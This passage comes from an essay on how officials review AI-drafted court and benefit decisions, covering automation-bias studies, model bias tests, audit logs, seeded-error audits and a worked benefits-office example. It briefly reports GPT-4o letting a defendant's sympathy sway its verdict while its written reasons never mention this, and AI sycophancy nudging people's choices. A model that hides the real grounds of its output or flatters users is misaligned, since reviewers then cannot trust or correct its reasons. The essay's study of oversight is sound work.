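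The nearest evidence is a 2019 experiment on predictions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. People who saw algorithmic advice about defendants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. This suggests that people keep a view once they have formed it, although in many cases the advice may have agreed with them. Keeping a view protects people from the machine's mistakes but also stops them from benefiting when it is right. If Worledge's students had settled every answer before seeing the assistant's, they might have avoided some of its mistakes, but they would have lost most of the time saved and perhaps some of the accuracy.

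*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that could search about 128,000 court opinions and draft text, along with training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

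The researchers classified the judges' prompts by the role they gave the assistant. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have settled the result already and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. The specific training appeared to make judges more likely to settle the result first. This is encouraging because it suggests that courts can teach the habit, but the study did not test whether judges who worked this way made better decisions.

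The trial's other results are favourable. In the typical district, giving judges the tool and training corresponded to 6.3 per cent more resolved cases a year, and appeals did not rise. A detection program classified more text in the judges' opinions as AI-written, although the increase for judges with the specific training could have been due to chance. When a GPT model compared opinions from before and after the course, it rated the later ones better 59 per cent of the time for the trained group and 42 per cent for the control group. The model may be biased towards prose that resembles its own, but its ratings matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers' ratings matched each other.

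None of these measures shows whether the judges checked what they signed. Mehmood and colleagues planted no errors, and they do not yet know how many decisions higher courts will reverse. A steady appeal rate is weak evidence of checking, because a party may see nothing to appeal in a fluent opinion even if the judge did not check it.

### What the experiments leave out

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 debt default requests a year. Worledge's students reviewed 12 cases in a four-hour session, with dinner and a $100 gift card. Their results are weak evidence of how court staff would review their two-hundredth file of the week. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones when a promotion leaves them fewer hours per application. If time pressure has the same effect on court staff, a tool that shortens review could improve accuracy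 at first, but the gain could disappear when managers raise the number of files each person must clear.

People may also develop very different reviewing habits when nobody is watching. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, included 141 who used AI to write up appointments. About 41 per cent of them said they corrected nearly all of the resulting notes, while 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The figures are self-reported, and some of the doctors may have had better tools or simpler appointments, but the average share of errors that judges catch could hide similar differences between them.

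The experiments also had no losing party to object to the draft. Such objections might help a reviewer catch many more errors than they would alone. But none of the experiments tested whether reviewers could detect an advocate's skilful omissions. Accidental errors in a neutral draft, like those in the medical studies, are probably easier to find because nobody has tried to hide them.

Regular audits with known mistakes could fill part of this gap by measuring people at their own jobs, over months and under their usual workload. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of the Default Assistant in the Los Angeles court. Experienced staff there may either learn which of its suggestions to distrust or stop opening the cited pages.

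## Applying the courts' tests to AI-drafted decisions

Courts developed their tests for drafts that a lawyer wrote for a client and a judge signed in a single case. An AI system differs from that lawyer in ways that make some tests easier to apply and others much less useful.

### What changes when a machine writes the draft

An AI system has no client who wants to win, so a reviewer has less reason to suspect deliberate omissions like the one in Chicopee's draft. But the system may still favour one kind of person over another. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made copies with each person's gender changed, and had several models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed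 no such difference. Both were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current products, but it does show that two systems an office might buy for the same job can differ in bias. An official couldn't notice this bias from a single summary, because they wouldn't see what the system would have written about the same person with a different gender.

Changing the instructions can also bias a model's decisions. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide a war-crimes appeal as a judge, how sympathetic the defendant seemed made no difference. When they asked it to assess the same conviction as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic, and its written reasons never mentioned this. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists other biases that researchers have found in models used as judges,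 mostly outside the law, such as favouring longer answers and claims that appeal to authority.

An AI system can also repeat one mistake in every case that raises the same issue. Nevada's description of its unemployment appeals tool, published by NASCIO, says the tool will make outcomes fairer by applying the law consistently. Consistency helps claimants only if the tool has the law right. The Nevada Independent reported that, in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents, though the department's director said the department had fixed both faults. Having many different signers may not reduce the risk of repeating a mistake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who consulted an AI system made more similar choices and moved towards the considerations it had raised.

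A reviewer's main advantage is that software can log what judges' chambers never recorded, including every version of the draft, every file the signer opened and every change.

Even a complete, tamper-proof log may not answer the question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can establish a legal fact only if it records what kind of events occurred, in legal terms, and how they were related. To establish that a person could have stopped an action, for example, the log must show that the person had the authority and enough time to do so, which a list of actions does not show.

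Likewise, a signature logged as "Opened 10:02, signed 10:17" does not establish that an official checked the claimant's payslip. A log showing that the official opened the payslip and then changed a date in the draft to match it is much stronger evidence. Janssen's argument is theoretical, since the planned experiment with expert panels had no results by July 2026. Janssen also accepts that a well-designed log can still be incomplete or dishonest.

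### Stating grounds first and hearing the affected person

The rule that a judge must state the grounds before inviting a draft applies almost unchanged to AI drafts. It produces a record of the signer's view that the drafter could not have influenced, and software can enforce it by locking the draft until the official has entered a result and reasons. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then displays the two side by side. An office should hide the AI's summary of the evidence as well as its recommendation, because a summary that omits the claimant's best document could influence the result the official enters.

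This takes time, because the official has to learn the case without the tool's help. It takes the least time when the official has already heard the evidence. Carl Stanfield of Nevada's employment department told Route Fifty that the department's referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for". They could write down their grounds as soon as the hearing ends. An official who works only from papers would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

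People sometimes abandon a view they have stated when an AI disagrees. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI suggestion. They switched 42.9 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them. They were about 6.5 times as likely to switch if the suggestion came with a written explanation, which an AI-drafted decision always has. Switching is often sensible, since the AI may be right, but an official who switches should have to record which evidence justified the change.

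An official could get around the rule by entering "not eligible under the regulations" in every case, or by asking another chatbot for the grounds. The office can make this harder by requiring the official to name a disputed fact, say what they found, and cite the page that supports the finding. An auditor can then search for identical wording across cases.

The test of whether the affected person had a chance to respond also applies to AI-drafted decisions, where it matters more. The plaintiff in Bright never saw his opponent's draft, but a benefit claimant may have no opponent at all, so the claimant may be the only person outside the office with a reason to look for mistakes. Claimants know when their job ended and which doctor's letter they sent in, so they are the best available check on omissions. They are less likely to notice that the draft misstates the law, especially without a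 lawyer.

An office could satisfy this test on paper by sending an unreadable notice with a three-day deadline, then citing the lack of objections as proof of accuracy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends checking whether people can use the procedure, how often it leads to corrections, and whether a different person re-examines the case. An office could also have the AI system that drafted the decision answer the objections, so that no person considers them.

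### Edits and leftover mistakes

The test that looks for substantive changes needs tightening. In Payne, somebody shortened a draft without removing its false citations. A signer can create the same appearance of independent work without reading the draft, by asking an AI system to cut a tenth of the text and vary the wording.

The test can also be unfair to a careful signer. Suppose an official rejects three drafts, gives better instructions each time and signs the fourth unchanged. Anyone who compares only the fourth draft with the signed decision will conclude that the official did nothing. The office therefore has to keep every draft and instruction, and the reviewer should count only changes that required the signer to consult the record or the law. A signer could fake such a change by inserting a wrong date and then correcting it, but the version history would show who inserted it.

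Leftover errors are still good evidence, and a statement the signer must have known was false, like the one in *Ingram*, is still a strong reason to reopen a decision. But a text without obvious errors is even less reassuring than it was when lawyers wrote the drafts, because AI prose usually reads smoothly and another program can remove the obvious mistakes before anyone sees them.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

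So running several different checkers over a draft is worthwhile, although Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take up much of the staff's time. The checkers should come from different developers if possible. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, acknowledges that agreement among its test systems was not independent evidence because they all came from one model family. An office could game the test by fixing only what the auditor's checker flags, so the auditor should not rely on a checker the office also uses.

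Software gives reviewers a new way to use an error left over from a draft. An auditor who finds a false statement of the rules in one decision can search for it in all the others. If 12 officials have signed 300 decisions containing the same mistake, it is probably not one person's lapse, and the office should reopen all 300, including those of claimants who never appealed.

### Can the signer explain the decision?

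The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that litigants may not question an official about how the official reached a decision, but an agency can question its own staff. An official who has thought about a case should be able to explain the decision, but an experiment on people who rate AI responses suggests that an official who has not thought about it may be able to explain it too.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two responses and then justify their choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of the swaps. When they missed one, they wrote as much as they did for their real choices, and some praised the response they had rejected. They had little at stake, so officials deciding real claims would probably notice more. But an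 official who has read a persuasive draft could repeat its reasons fluently without having weighed the evidence.

The test works better if the auditor asks about something the draft does not contain. The auditor could ask the official, with the draft closed, for the strongest evidence against the draft's conclusion and where it is in the file. Officials could prepare by having the AI system write answers, so the auditor should give no notice of the cases or questions.

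### How long the signer took

Signing time can show that an official did not have time to review a draft, but it cannot show that they reviewed it. Software measures this time better than the clerk's dates in Harris County, which did not show whether a judge had received the text earlier. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent mentions lawsuits against health insurers over automated denials in which doctors' reviews averaged 1.2 seconds. A person reading at an ordinary speed can read about five words in that time.

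Most cases are less clear. Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees need three to five minutes to check a draft, although a hearing can last up to five hours. A spokesperson for the same department later told The Nevada Independent that review could add 10 to 30 minutes. The longer estimate is more reassuring about the quality of review but implies smaller savings.

An official can pass a minimum-time test by leaving the draft open without reading it. The software could also require the official to scroll to the end or open each exhibit, but people can do both without reading. Making people wait doesn't necessarily make them more careful, either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an earlier experiment in which people searching images for rare targets still missed too many when they had to wait before answering.

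Better software may not solve the problem, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a review screen that set out the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the screen had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An office therefore needs to measure how many errors its officials catch, because officials can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

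### Adoption rates and the presumption of integrity

The Harris County adoption rate was hard to interpret because nobody knew how many of the proposed findings were wrong. An office using AI can estimate how many of its drafts are wrong by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. If 5 per cent are wrong, an official who catches every error and changes nothing else will adopt 95 per cent of drafts. One who catches only 40 per cent of the errors will adopt 98 per cent, so a difference of three percentage points can mean that most of the errors were missed.

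*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. That is true over many cases but not over a few. If 5 per cent of drafts contain an error, an official who catches 40 per cent of the errors would make two corrections in 100 drafts on average, but none about 13 per cent of the time.

Signers can lower an adoption rate by making cosmetic edits or by rejecting correct drafts to meet a quota. For that reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* advises auditors to combine correction rates with reviews of individual cases. The office should also decide in advance what counts as adoption, since a signer may start from a draft but keep little of its wording, as clinicians often did in the Dutch-language trial.

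The presumption of judicial integrity needs the biggest change. It is reasonable to presume that a signer is honest and impartial, even if they use software. But in practice the presumption also protects the claim that the signer reviewed the text adequately. Honest people often miss errors in drafts. An office that uses AI can measure how often its own staff miss them, and it controls the logs that a challenger would need.

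A better rule would presume good faith but treat a signature as proof of adequate review only if the office can produce recent test results. This goes further than McLachlin's presumption, though the Amsterdam court put a similar burden on Uber. One set of published results could cover thousands of decisions, so the office would not have to open its logs to every losing claimant.

An office might try to meet this rule with a written policy or certificate instead of results. Williams describes Withers v. City of Aberdeen, in which a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material.

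### A procedure for the signer and one for the auditor

An official who has to sign an AI-drafted decision could work in this order:

1. Make sure there is access to the whole file and authority to reject the draft.
2. Hear or read the evidence while the draft and the AI's recommendation stay hidden.
3. Record the result, the disputed facts and the evidence for each finding.
4. Open the draft, compare it with that record, and give a reason for any change of mind.
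5. Check each fact that decides the case against its source, then search the file for important evidence that the draft omits.
6. Send the draft to the affected person and consider the response. Return to step 3 if it raises something new.
7. Correct the draft and write a short reason for accepting or rejecting its conclusion.
8. Sign, and keep the initial record, all versions, the instructions to the AI and the response.

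*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several of these steps, including written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. If only disagreement needs an explanation, an official can approve a draft with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. An office that cannot follow the whole procedure for every case could begin with refusals, where a mistake may leave someone without money they need.

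The auditor's procedure is shorter:

1. Multiply the number of drafts by the time a proper review takes. If the total exceeds the hours available, the office cannot be reviewing them all properly.
2. Plant known errors, including omissions, and count both the errors caught and the correct drafts wrongly changed.
3. Have someone else decide a random sample of cases afresh, including cases where the official accepted the draft unchanged.
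4. Check that officials recorded their grounds before opening the drafts, and search for repeated wording and repeated mistakes.
5. Run pairs of files that differ only in a detail such as gender, as Rickman did.
6. Report the results to a named person who must act if they fall below a level set in advance.

### An invented benefits office

In an invented office, officials sign 1,000 AI-drafted benefit decisions a month, each 3,600 words long. At 240 words a minute, a draft takes 15 minutes to read, but the median signing time is four minutes. So for at least half of the drafts, officials have time to read at most about a quarter of the text. An official who interviewed the claimant could reasonably skip the background, so a short signing time doesn't prove carelessness.

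The auditor therefore runs a seeded-error test and plants one error in each of 50 drafts. Officials catch 20, which is 40 per cent. With only 50 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. Suppose that 5 per cent of ordinary drafts contain a real error and that officials catch these at the same rate. The number of wrong decisions issued each month is

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 30

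Using the two ends of the range instead of 40 per cent gives between 23 and 36 wrong decisions. The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain. If the office got it by deciding 200 cases afresh and finding ten wrong drafts, the true share of wrong drafts could be from 2.7 to 9 per cent. Even with the 40 per cent figure unchanged, that would put the number of wrong decisions between 16 and 54.

These figures leave out any mistakes the officials introduce. The officials correct 20 errors a month, but if they also wrongly changed 20 of the 950 correct drafts (about 2 per cent), the office would issue as many wrong decisions as it would without review.

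Suppose the office wants no more than ten wrong decisions a month. Officials would have to catch 40 of the 50 errors, twice as many as now. The table compares some options, assuming that the average signing time is also four minutes:

| Option | Share of errors caught | Wrong decisions issued | Review hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 40% | 30 | 67 |
| 15 minutes each, small improvement | 50% | 25 | 250 |
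| 15 minutes each, target met | 80% | 10 | 250 |
| 3 extra minutes to state grounds first | 51% | about 25 | 117 |

Reading every draft in full would take another 183 hours, which is more than one full-time employee's work. Each additional error caught would take about nine hours if full reading doubled the share of errors caught, or 37 hours if it raised the share only to 50 per cent. Nine hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a wrongful refusal that might cost someone months of income. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* points out that a Nevada court reviewing an unemployment appeal may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so such a mistake can be hard to correct later in that state.

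Stating grounds first would take less time if the officials had already interviewed the claimants and could do it in three minutes. It would have to raise the share of errors caught from 40 to about 51 per cent to catch as many extra errors per added minute as successful full reading. No experiment shows whether it would. The office could randomly assign half its officials to state their grounds first, but it would need more than 300 planted errors in each group to detect a gain that small reliably, which would take over six months at 50 a month in each group. A single month's test would clearly show an increase to 80 per cent.

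A more accurate AI system would also help, unless the office used it to process many more cases. Naito argues that the absolute number of serious failures matters, and that this number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the error rate in this office halved while the number of decisions tripled, officials would have to find 75 errors a month instead of 50.

### Planting errors without issuing them

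Airports have used seeded-error tests for years. Their software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the security officer afterwards that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

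But when 51 officers examined a sample of the images closely, they rated 34 per cent as having a visible flaw or showing an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who recognize the test can score well without being good at finding real threats. A benefits office should therefore base its test cases on mistakes its AI system has made. Nevada's wrong statute and overlooked documents would be good models.

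The planted errors also need to vary. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. Students found more Ts when the researchers added displays known to contain one and gave feedback on them. In a later experiment with two targets, the improvement depended on how often each target had appeared in the added displays. Reading a benefit decision is very different from looking for a letter, but if an office plants only wrong dates, its officials may improve only at finding wrong dates.

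The test may also overstate the share of errors that officials normally catch. Planting errors in 50 of 1,000 drafts roughly doubles the share that contain a mistake, from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, as Becker and colleagues found for images, the officials probably catch less than 40 per cent of errors in a month without a test.

The office must make sure that no claimant receives a planted error. It can use copies of closed cases, which it will never send out, but officials may notice the old dates. For live cases, the software should store the original draft and give the altered copy a hidden code. Whether the official signs or rejects the copy, the software withholds it, reveals the planted error and reopens the original for a real decision. A separate check stops any document with the code from leaving the office, and someone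 outside the team accounts for every altered copy each day. The office should leave out urgent cases, because reviewing the case again delays the decision.

Officials should know that the tests take place, but not which drafts are altered. The results are better for judging the office than for disciplining individuals, because each official sees only a few planted errors. If ten officials each receive five, an official who catches two might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 77 per cent.

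### If the decision is right, does it matter who made it?

A critic could reply that claimants need accurate decisions, whoever makes them. If an AI system is right more often than the officials, making sure that a person really decided could leave more claimants with the wrong result. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to Posner and Saran's experiment, found that a model reached the legally correct outcome in every test case, while judges did so in 52 per cent. Human judgment may also be less individual than its defenders assume. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few pieces of information could accurately model judges' bail decisions.

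This is a serious objection, and the mistakes AI systems make now are a weak answer to it, since the systems are likely to make fewer. The comparison with judges is limited because the experimenters designed cases with a known legal answer, while many benefit disputes depend on whether to believe the claimant. And an office knows how accurate its system is only because people who can decide cases without it have checked a sample. That is a reason to run audits and keep skilled staff, but it does not show that a person must consider every case.

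Accountability is a better reason, because a claimant who shows that a decision is wrong needs someone who understands the case, can change the decision and must answer for it. An official who signed without considering the case can't defend the decision, and may not know enough to see that the claimant is right. The company that built the system does not owe the claimant a decision. The claimant therefore has nobody who can explain or correct the result, even if the office is accurate on average.

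Claimants are also entitled to reasons, and a correct result can come with reasons that played no part in reaching it. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide the war-crimes appeal as a legal realist, a judge who lets policy and morality affect the outcome. It upheld the conviction every time, as it had before, but wrote a different kind of justification. People rationalize too, as the participants in the swapped-response experiment did. But if an official records grounds before seeing a draft, the claimant gets reasons that at least existed before the machine's text, and the official can be held to them in the next similar case.

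These arguments do not rule out automated decisions. A legislature could reasonably prefer a fast, accurate system for simple claims, provided that it says so openly and gives people a real human review when they ask for one. Putting an official's name on a decision that no official considered is much harder to justify. The claimant would wrongly believe that a person had weighed the case, and might not know to ask for the human review that the law offers for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.
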